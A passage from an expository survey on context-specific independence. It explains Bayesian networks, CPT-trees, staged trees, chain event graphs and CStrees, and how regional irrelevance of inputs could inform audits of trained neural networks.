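# Context-specific independence and the inputs that drive a neural network in particular regions

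## Neural networks, importance scores and conditional independence

Context-specific independence is a property of probability distributions. Two variables have it if knowing one gives no information about the other when a third variable takes a particular value. The two may still be closely related when the third takes some other value. *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 1996) formally defined the idea for a kind of statistical model explained below. A trained neural network can show the same pattern, with one input deciding the output in some cases and having no effect in others.

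Hospital medicine has many everyday examples, such as finding the cause of a patient's anaemia. A doctor checks the size of the red blood cells. If they are small, the usual cause is a lack of iron, so a test of the body's iron stores is informative and a vitamin B12 test generally adds little. If they are large, the B12 test becomes the informative one. This rule is not exact, since a person can lack both iron and B12, but a network trained on such records to predict the cause could easily learn that cell size determines which test matters. Anyone checking the network would want to know that it had. The common tools for checking mostly return one number per input.

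### A trained network as a function

A neural network takes in numbers describing a case and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results along with a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total z, most often max(0, z), called ReLU. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on up to the output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples.

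After training, a neural network's weights no longer change, so the network is a fixed function f that takes a list of inputs x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a number f(x). For a network that sorts cases into classes, the number is usually the score for one class. Even when a chatbot picks its words at random, its network is a fixed function that computes the probabilities, and the random draw comes afterward.

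An auditor can evaluate this function f at any input x, change one entry of x, and evaluate it again. The auditor can even try combinations of entries that have never occurred in a real case, which people who study patients or economies can't do. Many methods for explaining models need only this kind of access, so they work equally well on a neural network or a collection of decision trees. Others also need the derivatives of f, and therefore access to the model's internals.

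A network's dependence on its inputs may vary across the input space because of how the network is built. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) point out in *Regional Explanations* that a network built from ReLU units divides the input space into regions and computes a linear formula (plus a constant) in each one. The coefficients can differ between regions, and an input's coefficient can be zero in one region and large in the next. The architecture permits exact zeros over regions large enough to matter, but doesn't guarantee them.

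### Scores for one prediction and scores for a whole dataset

Feature attribution gives each of a model's inputs, or "features", a number meant to show whether and how strongly the model's output depends on it. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the result as a list of d numbers that divides credit or blame for a prediction among the d inputs.

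That describes a local score, which explains a single prediction, such as why this patient got this output. A global importance score gives each input one number for the model's behaviour over the whole distribution of data. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, also distinguish between explaining an individual prediction and explaining behaviour across a dataset. According to *φ-Table* (2025), the common way to turn local scores into global ones is to average their absolute values over a sample of cases, which yields a ranking of the inputs. Three ways of scoring are common.

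Permutation importance measures how much a trained model's performance drops, on a chosen measure, when the values of one input are shuffled among the cases in a dataset with known answers. The shuffling is repeated several times, and the average drop is that input's global importance score. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, gives the example of a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes with an R² of 0.356 (R² is, roughly, the share of the variation that the model accounts for). Shuffling a blood measurement labelled s5 lowers R² by an average of 0.204, compared with 0.176 for body mass index, 0.088 for blood pressure and 0.056 for sex.

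The gradient of f at x gives each input a local score, the partial derivative of f with respect to that input. This is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Computing the gradient takes little computation, since one backward pass through the network produces all the partial derivatives.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In a model, an input's Shapley value for a given case is the average change in the model's expected output when that input is revealed, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed one at a time. SHAP is the family of methods that estimates these values. Estimation is usually necessary because the exact calculation involves every subset of the inputs, and Sarpong and Commey put its practical limit at about 20 inputs.

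An example of this averaging from the same survey is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), with each input set to 0 until it is revealed. If x₁ is revealed first, the output stays at 0, and revealing x₂ then raises it to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the other order x₁ gets all the credit, so each input has an average score of 1/2. If x₁ is instead set to 1 before it is revealed, with x₂ still set to 0, revealing x₁ changes nothing in either order. The scores are then 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, even though the function and the prediction are the same.

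A network needs a value for every input before it can compute anything, so removing an input means choosing what to put in its place. Covert and colleagues found that 26 methods, including SHAP and permutation importance, all work by simulating the removal of inputs. The methods differ in how they remove an input, which behaviour of the model they examine (such as one prediction or the error over a dataset), and how they summarise the results as a number. Some replace the input with zero. Permutation importance and the standard version of SHAP use values drawn from the data without regard to the remaining inputs. Others draw values that are plausible given the remaining inputs, which is harder to do.

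Because of these choices, such a score differs from a measure of statistical dependence. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package of importance methods, explains that scores based on a model's error measure how much the model relies on an input to predict well under one particular scheme of shuffling, resampling or refitting. Probability theory has an older vocabulary for the claim that one thing makes no difference to another.

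### Independence and conditional independence

Two variables are independent when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable when this is true once the third variable's value is known.

Suppose a bag holds two bent coins. The first lands heads with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Someone draws a coin at random, without showing which, and flips it twice. Before any flip, the chance of heads on the second flip is 0.5. If the first flip lands heads, the coin is probably the first one, and the chance of heads on the second flip rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. So the flips are dependent. But if we know which coin it is, the chance of heads on the second flip is 0.9 for the first coin and 0.1 for the second coin, however the first flip landed, so the flips are conditionally independent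 given the coin.

In symbols, Z is independent of Y given X when

P(z | x, y) = P(z | x)

for all values x, y and z of the three variables (leaving out combinations that have probability zero). The phrase "for all values" deserves attention. It is not enough that the equation holds for the first coin. If the second coin had some odd memory, so that its second flip tended to repeat its first, the flips would no longer be conditionally independent given the coin, even though nothing about the first coin had changed.

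### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network, which is unrelated to a neural network despite the shared word, is a diagram with a set of tables attached. The diagram has one node for each variable and arrows between some of the nodes, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. An arrow from one node to another represents direct dependence and makes the first node a parent of the second. Arrows often run from cause to effect, but they don't have to.

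The missing arrows indicate independence. Given the values of its parents, each variable is independent of every other variable except those downstream of it. For the bent coins, the diagram has an arrow from the coin to each of the two flips. There is no arrow between the flips, which means they are independent given the coin.

Each node has a conditional probability table (CPT), which lists the variable's distribution for every combination of its parents' values. The coin has no parents, so its table has a single line, which gives each coin a probability of 0.5. Each flip's table has two lines, with the probability of heads at 0.9 for the first coin and 0.1 for the second. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of the matching entries, so the chance of drawing the first coin and then seeing two heads is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405.

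A conditional probability table (CPT) doubles in size with each true-or-false parent, so a variable with three such parents needs eight rows. Some of these rows may repeat in a systematic way. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a variable X with parents U, V and W, where the probability of X doesn't depend on V or W when U is true. One number then covers all four rows with U true, and the four rows with U false keep their own, so five numbers replace eight. The diagram still needs arrows from V and W to X because both matter when U is false, but it cannot show on its own that V and W stop mattering when U is true.

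### The selector function

The smallest function that behaves this way on both sides has three inputs, s, a and b, each 0 or 1. The output f(s, a, b) equals a when s = 1 and b when s = 0. Electronic engineers call this function a two-to-one multiplexer, but it is called the selector function here.

| s | a | b | f(s, a, b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
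| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing neighbouring rows that differ only in b shows where b matters. The output changes from 0 to 1 in both pairs in the top half of the table, where s = 0, but in neither pair in the bottom half, where s = 1. So b matters only when s = 0. Comparing rows that differ only in a shows that a matters only when s = 1. The input s is a switch input, meaning that its value determines which of the other inputs affect the output. In the anaemia example, s is the size of the red cells, a is the iron test and b is the B12 test.

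Probabilities lead to the same conclusion. If all eight rows are equally likely, the chance that the output is 1 is 3/4 when b = 1 and 1/4 when b = 0, so the output and b are dependent. When s = 0, these chances are 1 and 0. When s = 1, they are both 1/2, so the output doesn't depend on b. The output is still not conditionally independent of b given s, because that would require the chances to match at both values of s. A Bayesian network with arrows from s, a and b into the output needs all three arrows, and only repeated entries in the CPT show that b has no effect in half of all cases.

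A neural network can compute the selector function exactly with two ReLU units:

f(s, a, b) = max(0, a + s − 1) + max(0, b − s).

When s = 1, the first term equals a and the second is zero for either value of b. When s = 0, the first term is zero and the second equals b. This network is built by hand, and whether training produces anything so clean in a large network is an empirical question.

A context is an assignment of particular values to some of the variables, such as s = 1. Continuous inputs need a broader concept. Amoukou and Brunel use a function of six inputs that equals a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ when X₆ ≤ 0 and a₃X₃ + a₄X₄ when X₆ > 0. This is the selector function again, with real numbers in place of bits, but the condition X₆ > 0 covers infinitely many values of X₆ instead of assigning one. Here, "region" will mean any set of inputs, whatever its shape.

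### The question for an audit

An audit here is a check on what a trained network's outputs depend on. A regulator might want to know whether a lending model uses an applicant's postcode, or a hospital whether a diagnostic model relies on which machine took the scan. Attribution scores are a common first step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, rates them as useful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but insufficient for explaining the internal computation.

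Suppose postcode has no effect on the lending model's output for the nine in ten applicants who have a credit history, but decides the outcome for the rest. A global importance score combines the two groups into one figure for postcode. A statement about regions would keep them separate: postcode has no effect for applicants with a credit history and a large effect for those without. Unlike a score, this statement can be plainly false. An auditor can try to refute its first half by changing the postcodes of applicants with a credit history and checking whether the output changes.

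Finding the regions is difficult. With 20 binary inputs there are 3²⁰ contexts, about 3.5 billion, since each input can be 0, 1 or left open. Testing a large number of them on limited data will turn up some differences by chance, and the true boundary between regions may not match any short list of input values.

No established method for auditing neural networks is built on context-specific independence, so there is no track record to show whether an audit should test for dependence that holds only in some regions instead of reporting one score per input. Any case for doing so has to come from related work on feature attribution, statistical testing, formal proofs about what fixes a network's output, and graphical models such as Bayesian networks.

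## Context-specific independence and the trees that represent it

Researchers in graphical models have worked on this kind of dependence the longest. Boutilier and colleagues pointed out that by 1996 at least two commercial programs for building Bayesian networks had a shortcut for entering tables whose rows repeat systematically. Their paper defined the independence behind those repeats and gave a procedure for working out what follows from it.

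### The definition

Let X, Y, Z and C be sets of variables with no members in common, and let c be one assignment of values to the variables in C. X and Y are independent given Z and the context c if

P(X | Z, c, Y) = P(X | Z, c) whenever P(Y, Z, c) > 0.

Capital letters range over all values while c is fixed, so the equation must hold for every combination of values of X, Y and Z, but only in the context c. If it holds for every assignment to C, it is ordinary conditional independence given Z and C.

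The selector function is an example, with its output F as X, b as Y, a as Z and s = 1 as the context. The equation holds because F equals a when s = 1, but it fails when s = 0.

The equation holds without a in Z when all eight rows are equally likely, but Z must include a when the inputs are related. If a and b usually agree, then b carries information about a, and therefore about F, even though b isn't used to compute F when s = 1. Conditioning on a removes this effect.

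The definition applies only where P(Y, Z, c) > 0, so if a and b always agree, it skips the combinations in which they differ. When s = 1, F is then independent of b given a, and also of a given b. Because the definition depends only on the distribution, it cannot distinguish between two inputs that always agree.

### Deleting edges that do nothing

An analyst can check such a statement about a variable and its parents directly in the CPT. In the selector's CPT, the rows with s = 1 don't change with b, so the edge from b to F has no effect in that context. Boutilier and colleagues call such an edge vacuous. B(c) is the whole network B without the edges that are vacuous in context c.

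For variables further apart, the standard test of independence in a Bayesian network is d-separation, which considers every path between two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. A node with a known value blocks a path through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at that node. A head-to-head node blocks the path only if its own value and the values of everything downstream of it are unknown. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent. Boutilier and colleagues apply the same rule to the reduced network B(c). X and Y are CSI-separated given Z in context c if Z and C together d-separate them in B(c).

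Suppose b is the vitamin B12 test from the anaemia example, and add a variable d for the laboratory that ran it, with an arrow from d to b. In the full network, a path leads from d through b to the output F, so the laboratory may be relevant to F. When s = 1, the edge from b to F disappears and no path from d to F remains, so the laboratory is irrelevant to F. We can't read this from F's own table, because the table doesn't include d.

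The paper has two theorems about this procedure. The first, soundness, is that every independence the procedure finds holds in any distribution that fits the network and the local statements about its tables. The second, a form of completeness, is that for any network and any set of local statements, some distribution fits them and has only the independences the procedure finds. If the second theorem were right, no method could find more independences from the structure alone.

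The second theorem is too strong if taken literally. *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2013) notes that the structure can force an independence that CSI-separation does not find directly, and that finding it may take reasoning by cases. For example, suppose arrows run from Y to T and from T to X, and a switch s is a parent of both T and X. T depends on Y only when s = 1, and X depends on T only when s = 0. One of the two links is therefore always broken, and since Y and s are independent, X and Y are independent even when s is unknown. But with no context given, there are no edges to delete, so the path from Y through T to X stays open and CSI-separation misses the independence. Running it once for s = 1 and once for s = 0 would reveal the independence.

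*Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (2020) reports that CSI-separation misses many important independences in practice. The paper's search method therefore looks for extra variables such that the independence holds for each of their values, then checks a further condition that allows it to drop them. In the small network, the extra variable is s, and the condition is that s is independent of Y.

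An algorithm can check any ordinary conditional independence in a Bayesian network's graph in time proportional to the size of the graph. But verifying an arbitrary context-specific independence is coNP-hard, according to a 2019 result by Corander and colleagues that *First-Order Context-Specific Likelihood Weighting in Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2022) cites, so no known method is fast in every case, and there probably isn't one.

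Context-specific independence is easier to check between a model's output and its inputs. Because the inputs are the output's parents, the output's conditional probability table (CPT) is enough to determine whether it holds, but that table can be very large.

### Trees in place of tables

Boutilier and colleagues replace the table with a decision tree, which they call a CPT-tree. Each internal node tests one parent, each branch is one of its values, and each leaf holds a distribution for the child variable. Here are two such trees for the selector function, written out as their paths from root to leaf:

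| Tree with s at the root | Tree with b at the root |
| --- | --- |
| s = 1, a = 1: output 1 | b = 1, s = 1, a = 1: output 1 |
| s = 1, a = 0: output 0 | b = 1, s = 1, a = 0: output 0 |
| s = 0, b = 1: output 1 | b = 1, s = 0: output 1 |
| s = 0, b = 0: output 0 | b = 0, s = 1, a = 1: output 1 |
| | b = 0, s = 1, a = 0: output 0 |
| | b = 0, s = 0: output 0 |

Their test for irrelevance uses only the shape of the tree. A parent's edge is vacuous in a context if the parent appears on none of the paths consistent with that context. With s at the root, only the first two paths are consistent with s = 1, and neither contains b, so b is irrelevant when s = 1. The same test shows that a is irrelevant when s = 0.

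With b at the root, the test fails because b appears on all four paths consistent with s = 1. The function is the same, so b is still irrelevant, but the evidence is in the leaves, where the two paths with b = 1 and s = 1 end in the same outputs as the matching paths with b = 0. Boutilier and colleagues prove that no test on the tree's shape alone could do better, because if a parent appears on a consistent path, some choice of numbers in the leaves would make it matter. So a positive result from this test is reliable, but a negative one may only reflect the order in which the tree splits on the variables.

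A tree also makes it easy to work within a context c, because one pass through it produces the smaller tree that applies once c is known. But in the worst case, the smallest tree is exponentially larger than a description that uses arbitrary logical conditions to divide the parents' values into regions.

The savings can be large when a variable depends on different parents in different contexts. In one of the paper's examples, a binary variable X has five binary parents, A and B₁ to B₄. It depends only on B₁ and B₂ when A is true and only on B₃ and B₄ when A is false. A plain table for X has 2⁵ = 32 entries. We can instead introduce two new variables, one for the value X would take if A were true and one for the value it would take if A were false. Each has two parents and a table of four entries. A multiplexer then copies the first variable to X when A is true and the second when A is false.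 This multiplexer is the selector function, with A in the role of s. Its eight entries are fixed in advance, so only the eight entries in the two smaller tables have to be estimated.

Context-specific independence also shortens calculations. One way to compute probabilities in a complex network is to fix a few variables, solve the simpler network that results, and repeat this for every combination of their values. If the variables are the parents U, V and W from the earlier example, this takes five rounds instead of eight, because V and W don't need to be fixed when U is true.

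The distributions in real probability tables are rarely identical. Boutilier and colleagues consider a tree in which two parents have only a weak influence in some context, so three leaves hold slightly different distributions. They suggest treating the three as equal, which makes the tree smaller but less accurate. They measure the loss of accuracy by cross-entropy, roughly how much worse the simplified probabilities predict than the original ones. The resulting independence is approximate and depends on how much error the analyst will accept.

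### A staged tree for the noisy selector

A CPT-tree describes one variable given its parents, while a staged tree, which Smith and Anderson introduced in 2008, describes all the variables together. It starts from an event tree, which branches on each variable in a fixed order. Each internal node represents the values of the variables so far and has a distribution for the next variable. Nodes with the same distribution belong to the same stage and get the same colour.

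The usual definition requires probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so the example needs some noise. Let s, a and b be independent fair coin flips, and let the output F equal the selected bit with probability 0.9 and its opposite with probability 0.1. The tree branches on s, a, b and F in that order, with one node for s, two for a, four for b and eight for F, for a total of 15 internal nodes and 16 leaves.

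The node for s is a stage by itself. The two nodes for a share a stage, because a is a fair coin whatever s was, and the four nodes for b share another. The eight nodes for F fall into two stages, red and blue:

| s | a | b | P(F = 1) | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | blue |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | red |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | blue |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | red |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | blue |
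| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | blue |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | red |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | red |

F depends on an earlier variable if changing that variable while holding the others fixed ever changes the colour. *Bayesian Causal Effect Estimation for Categorical Data using Staged Tree Models* (2025) states the rule formally for ordinary conditional independence, where the colour must stay the same under such changes in every context. Context-specific independence requires this only within the given context. In the four rows with s = 1, changing b never changes the colour, so F is independent of b given a in that context. Likewise, F is independent of a given b in the context s = 0, because changing a never changes the colour in those four rows.

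This also works if b comes first in the tree. The nodes for F then appear in a different order but keep their colours, and the comparison is the same. The CPT-tree with b at the root failed because its test did not take into account what was in the leaves, whereas a stage is defined by the probabilities.

The colours also reduce the number of probabilities to estimate. The uncoloured tree needs 15, one for each internal node. An ordinary Bayesian network needs 11, because it represents the three inputs as independent but keeps all eight rows of the table for F. Replacing that table with the CPT-tree rooted at s reduces the total to seven. The staged tree needs only five, since it also uses the fact that F has the same distribution at s = 1, a = 1 as at s = 0, b = 1. Any Bayesian network over discrete variables can be redrawn as a staged tree, but most staged trees have no equivalent Bayesian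 network.

### Merging the tree into a chain event graph

A tree doubles in size with every binary variable, so it soon becomes too large to fit on a page. A chain event graph draws the same model more compactly by merging nodes if all the branches and colours that follow them are the same. Such nodes are in the same position, which is a stricter condition than being in the same stage because a stage concerns only the next step.

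Shenvi and Smith (2020), in *Constructing a Chain Event Graph from a Staged Tree*, give an algorithm that starts by merging all the leaves into one final node, the sink. It then moves towards the root one level at a time, merging nodes that have the same colour and whose matching branches lead to the same nodes. They prove that this loses no information, so the staged tree can be recovered from the chain event graph.

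In the noisy selector, the 16 leaves merge into the sink, and the eight nodes for F merge into two, one red and one blue. Of the four nodes for b, the two with s = 0 merge, because both lead to blue when b = 0 and to red when b = 1. The two with s = 1 stay separate, because both branches go to red when a = 1 and to blue when a = 0. The two nodes for a share a stage but don't merge, because their branches lead to different nodes. Merging reduces the number of internal nodes from 15 to eight and the number of branches from 30 to 16.

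An irrelevant input is now easy to see, because both of its values lead from one node to the same next node. This happens for b when s = 1 and for a when s = 0.

Event trees can also omit impossible branches, such as those for how much alcohol a teetotaller drinks. Shenvi and Smith use this for processes in which some people never reach a given step. In a Bayesian network, that impossibility would be hard to see among the zeros in the probability tables.

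### Context-specific, partial and local independence

Nodes can share a colour without corresponding to a single context. Varando, Carli and Leonelli (2022), in *Staged Trees and Asymmetry-Labeled DAGs*, distinguish three kinds of asymmetric independence and illustrate them with a dataset on the people aboard the Titanic. The dataset records each person's class (first, second, third or crew), gender, survival and age group (adult or child).

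| Kind | What is equal | Example from the Titanic tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context-specific | In one context, the distribution is the same for every value of the other variable | Among the crew, age is independent of gender and survival |
| Partial | In one context, the distribution is the same for some values of the other variable but not all | The share of women is the same in first and second class |
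| Local | Two distributions are equal, with no wider pattern | Women in third class survived at the same rate as men in first class |

Partial independence requires a variable with at least three values, because equality across both values of a binary variable is already context-specific independence. The noisy selector also has local equalities. Its red stage includes both s = 1, a = 1, b = 0 and s = 0, a = 0, b = 1, which differ in all three variables.

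In the table, age is independent of everything else among the crew only because the dataset contains no children in the crew. The model also gives women and girls in third class the same survival rate as men and boys in first class, although the rates in the passenger counts were 46 and 34 per cent. The algorithm that learned the tree merged the two rates because it was minimising the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines misfit with a penalty for each number the model has to estimate. With 2,201 people, that penalty is ln 2201, or about 7.7 points, and keeping them apart would have improved the fit by less than that. Two nodes in the same stage of a learned tree therefore have probabilities that the data did not justify separating, but that may still differ.

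The staged tree describes the Titanic data better than the best Bayesian network by the same score, with a BIC of 10,440 against 10,502 (lower is better).

### Labelled graphs

The colours of a large tree are hard to read, so Varando and colleagues convert the tree back into a directed acyclic graph (DAG), the kind of diagram a Bayesian network uses. They label the dependence on each edge as context, partial, both context and partial, local or total, where total means that they found no asymmetry. They call the result an asymmetry-labelled DAG.

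The labelled graphs of the 2013 paper can express only context-specific independence, but the label on an edge lists the contexts in which the edge is vacuous. An asymmetry-labelled graph covers all three kinds but omits the contexts. Someone who wants to know which inputs matter in which region could read this from the older labels, but would have to look it up in the tree if the newer labels suggested there was something to find.

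Asymmetry was common in the nine standard real-world datasets that Varando and colleagues studied. They learned a Bayesian network for each dataset and then refined it into a staged tree, which had the better BIC every time. Across the nine datasets, 74 of the 116 edges had some form of asymmetry. Edges with total dependence were still in the majority for the data on breast cancer, credit approval and liver disease, although the paper describes asymmetry as the rule for every dataset. When the algorithm was allowed to add only context-specific independences, the number of asymmetric edges fell from 74 to 42, with none in the breast cancer data. A good part of the asymmetry in these datasets is therefore not context-specific independence.

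A survey of 8,938 Italian companies provides an example of context-specific independence. The data has 15 variables, and the full tree would have more than 100,000 leaves. In the Bayesian network, only two of the other variables bear directly on whether a company's revenue grew: its number of employees, and whether it had made innovations other than new products or services. Varando and colleagues drew a small tree for these three variables alone. In this model, company size determines whether such innovations make a difference to the probability of growth. For companies with more than 250 employees, the probability was 0.61 with or without them. For medium-sized companies, it was 0.61 for those that had innovated and lower for those that had not. Small companies that had not innovated had the lowest probability, 0.47.

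### CStrees

Duarte and Solus (2021), in *Representation of Context-Specific Causal Models with Observational and Interventional Data*, restrict the tree instead of summarising it. In their CStrees, every stage must be a context, meaning that it consists of all the nodes that agree on some fixed set of earlier values. The four nodes in the red stage of the noisy selector have no value in common, so the stage must be split into two, one for s = 1, a = 1 and one for s = 0, b = 1. The blue stage must also be split in two. The CStree therefore needs seven probabilities, as many as the network with a CPT-tree.

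In exchange, the model can be drawn as a few ordinary network diagrams, one for each context that matters. For the noisy selector, the diagram for s = 1 has a single arrow from a to F, and the diagram for s = 0 has a single arrow from b to F. A third diagram, with no context fixed, has arrows from all three inputs. Duarte and Solus prove that such a collection captures everything in the CStree, and that ordinary d-separation within each diagram gives all the independences that hold in its context.

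They applied this to a dataset on heart disease risk in about 1,800 men, with six binary variables. Their tree has 15 stages, where an uncoloured one would have 63. In this tree, the ratio of two blood lipoproteins does not depend on blood pressure, physical work or mental work among men who don't smoke. Among smokers it depends on blood pressure, and among smokers whose blood pressure is below 140 it also depends on physical work. Family history of heart disease is independent of the other five variables.

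Leonelli and Varando (2022), in *Structural Learning of Simple Staged Trees*, analysed the same data with a different restricted class of tree and found a different switch. In their model the lipoprotein ratio is independent of all the other variables among men with a family history of heart disease. Both models fit the data reasonably well, but they can't both be right, since in the first one family history is unrelated to the other variables. With this much data, which variable appears to act as the switch can depend on the kind of tree the analyst fits.

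### Learning the stages, and how fast the problem grows

The number of possible models explains why the choice of method matters so much. Duarte and Solus give these counts for binary variables:

| Variables | Bayesian network diagrams | CStrees | Staged trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 25 | 96 | 180 |
| 4 | 543 | 59,136 | 2,980,800 |
| 5 | 29,281 | about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 6 | 3,781,503 | about 1.1 × 10²² | about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ |

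Searching all possible staged trees is infeasible, so the usual algorithms are greedy. The most common one fixes the order of the variables and starts with every node in its own stage. It tries merging each pair of stages at the same level, keeps the merger that most improves the BIC, and repeats until no merger improves it. A common shortcut is to learn a Bayesian network first, convert it to a staged tree and start merging from there. *Estimating Staged Event Tree Models via Hierarchical Clustering on the Simplex* (2026) instead groups the nodes by hierarchical clustering of their probabilities.

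These methods are quick on small problems. Varando and colleagues' merging step took at most about three seconds on each of their nine datasets, the largest of which had 17 variables. Their version that adds only context-specific independences took 411 seconds on that dataset because it checks every possible context at each step.

Learning the stages exactly takes far more data than making reasonable predictions. In simulations with six binary variables, Duarte and Solus found that 10,000 samples brought the learned CStree close to the true one, provided the true tree had no more than a third of the possible stages. Recovering almost all such trees exactly took 100,000 samples. Many applications have far less data. Filigheddu, Leonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Using Staged Tree Models for Health Data*, studied fungal infections with 12 variables, which gives a tree of 6,144 leaves, and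 had about 130 patients. They limited how many variables could directly influence each variable. They say current algorithms can handle dozens of variables at most.

Chain event graphs only partly solve the problem of drawing such trees. Leonelli and Varando found that trees learned from data often merge very little, because nodes near the root can only merge if everything below them matches. They proposed simple staged trees, in which any two nodes that share a stage must also share a position. On one dataset this cut the number of positions from 168 to 14, but the BIC was clearly worse, at 12,359 compared with 11,414. An ordinary Bayesian network also had a better BIC than the simple tree on that dataset, at 11,801.

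The effect on prediction is small. Duarte and Solus generated random staged trees on seven binary variables, drew 10,000 training samples from each, and found that CStrees predicted missing values about as well as unrestricted staged trees. But they tested each tree on only ten further samples, which is enough to rule out a large loss in accuracy but not a loss of one or two percentage points. Leonelli and Varando (2024), in *Context-Specific Refinements of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, compared classifiers on 19 datasets, using ten random splits of each into training and test data. Refining a Bayesian network classifier into a staged tree sometimes raised and sometimes lowered its accuracy, and they call the difference marginal.

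The same paper reports one exception, in simulated data where the class depends on the exclusive-or of up to 15 binary inputs. The accuracy of most of the classifiers fell drastically as inputs were added, but the naive staged tree, which allows only as many stages at each level as there are classes, stayed accurate. Its stages can group nodes in any pattern, and here it is enough to group them by whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Context-specific independence can't explain the result, because every input to an exclusive-or matters in every context.

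### Distributions over discrete variables

All of these models describe a probability distribution over variables with finitely many values. A staged tree learned from hospital records describes the patients and how their doctors classified them. To describe a trained network instead, an analyst would have to put the network's output at the end of the tree. The stages at that last level would then show which combinations of inputs give the same output. With 20 binary inputs, that level has over a million nodes, and a sample of ordinary size would miss most of them.

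*Staged Event Trees for Transparent Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) describes how to use such a tree for interventions, in which someone sets a variable instead of observing it. The intervention replaces the probabilities on that variable's branches and leaves all the others unchanged. An auditor who changes one input of a network does much the same but doesn't need to estimate any probabilities.

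Continuous inputs have to be cut into bins first. Leonelli and Varando used bins with equal numbers of cases. Two such bins split an input at its median, but the model's behaviour may change at a different value. In Amoukou and Brunel's six-input function, it changes at X₆ = 0. If most cases have X₆ above zero, the median is also above zero, so the lower bin contains cases from both sides of the change, and all four of the other inputs in the formula appear to matter within that bin. A later version of the definition, context-set specific independence (CSSI), removes the need for bins by replacing the single assignment c with a region of joint values.

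## What it means for a trained network to ignore an input in a region

Saying that a lending model ignores postcode for applicants with a credit history could mean that postcode never changes the model's output for these applicants, that it changes the output only slightly or only in rare cases, or that it is unrelated to whether they repay. The third meaning is about borrowers, so testing the model can't show whether it is true.

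### Exact, approximate and real-world irrelevance

Let R be a region and i one of the network's inputs. The exact claim is that

f(x) = f(x′) for all x and x′ in R that differ only in input i.

A single pair with different outputs refutes this claim, but checking pairs can't prove it if R contains infinitely many points, so a proof has to use the network's weights. The claim doesn't cover changes to input i that move a point out of R, because both points in a pair must lie in R.

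The approximate claim allows small changes and rare exceptions. An auditor draws a case X from a stated distribution over R and makes a copy X′ with a new value for input i. The new value also comes from a stated distribution, limited to values that keep X′ in R. The claim is that

P(|f(X) − f(X′)| > t) ≤ α.

Here t is the tolerance, the largest change in output that still counts as no dependence, and α is the largest acceptable share of exceptions. The exact claim implies the approximate one for every t and α, but a network that switches smoothly between its inputs may satisfy only the approximate one.

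Depending on t and α, a network can count as ignoring an input that still affects decisions. If a bank approves applicants who score above 0.5, a change of 0.01 is enough to reverse the decision for someone at 0.495. Setting α to 0.01 lets postcode decide the outcome for one applicant in a hundred, and those applicants may all live in the same district. Small effects can also add up, so ten inputs that each move the output by at most 0.01 on their own could together move it by 0.1.

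A narrow region makes almost any tolerance easy to meet. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ depends on x₂, but in the strip where x₁ and x₂ differ by less than 0.01, changing x₂ alone changes the output by less than 0.02. A claim that a network approximately ignores input i in a region R is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how far input i can vary within R.

The real-world claim replaces the network's output with the outcome Y:

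P(Y | x) = P(Y | x′) for all x and x′ in R that differ only in input i.

The claim that an input doesn't help to predict the real outcome in a region neither implies that the network ignores the input there nor follows from it. Postcode might help to predict default among applicants with a credit history, but the network might ignore it because there were too few examples to learn from. Or postcode might predict nothing among these applicants, and the network might use it anyway because of a chance pattern in the training data. The staged trees for heart disease and company growth represent claims about the real world.

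Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's true characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. An auditor can change the number for age without changing anyone's age. The numbers cause the output, however the characteristics themselves are causally related. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, make the same distinction by treating a trained network as a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes. Substituting out the hidden units leaves one equation that computes the output from the inputs and describes the network rather than the world.

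### Regions in place of single values

*On Discovery of Local Independence over Continuous Variables via Neural Contextual Decomposition* (Hwang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) explains that context-specific independence doesn't carry over to continuous variables because a dataset contains few cases, if any, in which a continuous variable has a given exact value, too few to test for independence at that value.

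An auditor can set an input to an exact value, such as X₆ = 0.3, and run the network. But a context that fixes one exact value covers a zero share of all cases, and describing a region would take infinitely many such contexts. Some regions also have a boundary that depends on two inputs jointly, and contexts can't fully describe those regions.

The formal definition of context-set specific independence (CSSI) starts with a region R of positive probability and a set A of inputs. Y is independent of the remaining inputs, given those in A and the region R, if

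p(y | x) = p(y | x′) for every y and all x and x′ in R that agree on the inputs in A.

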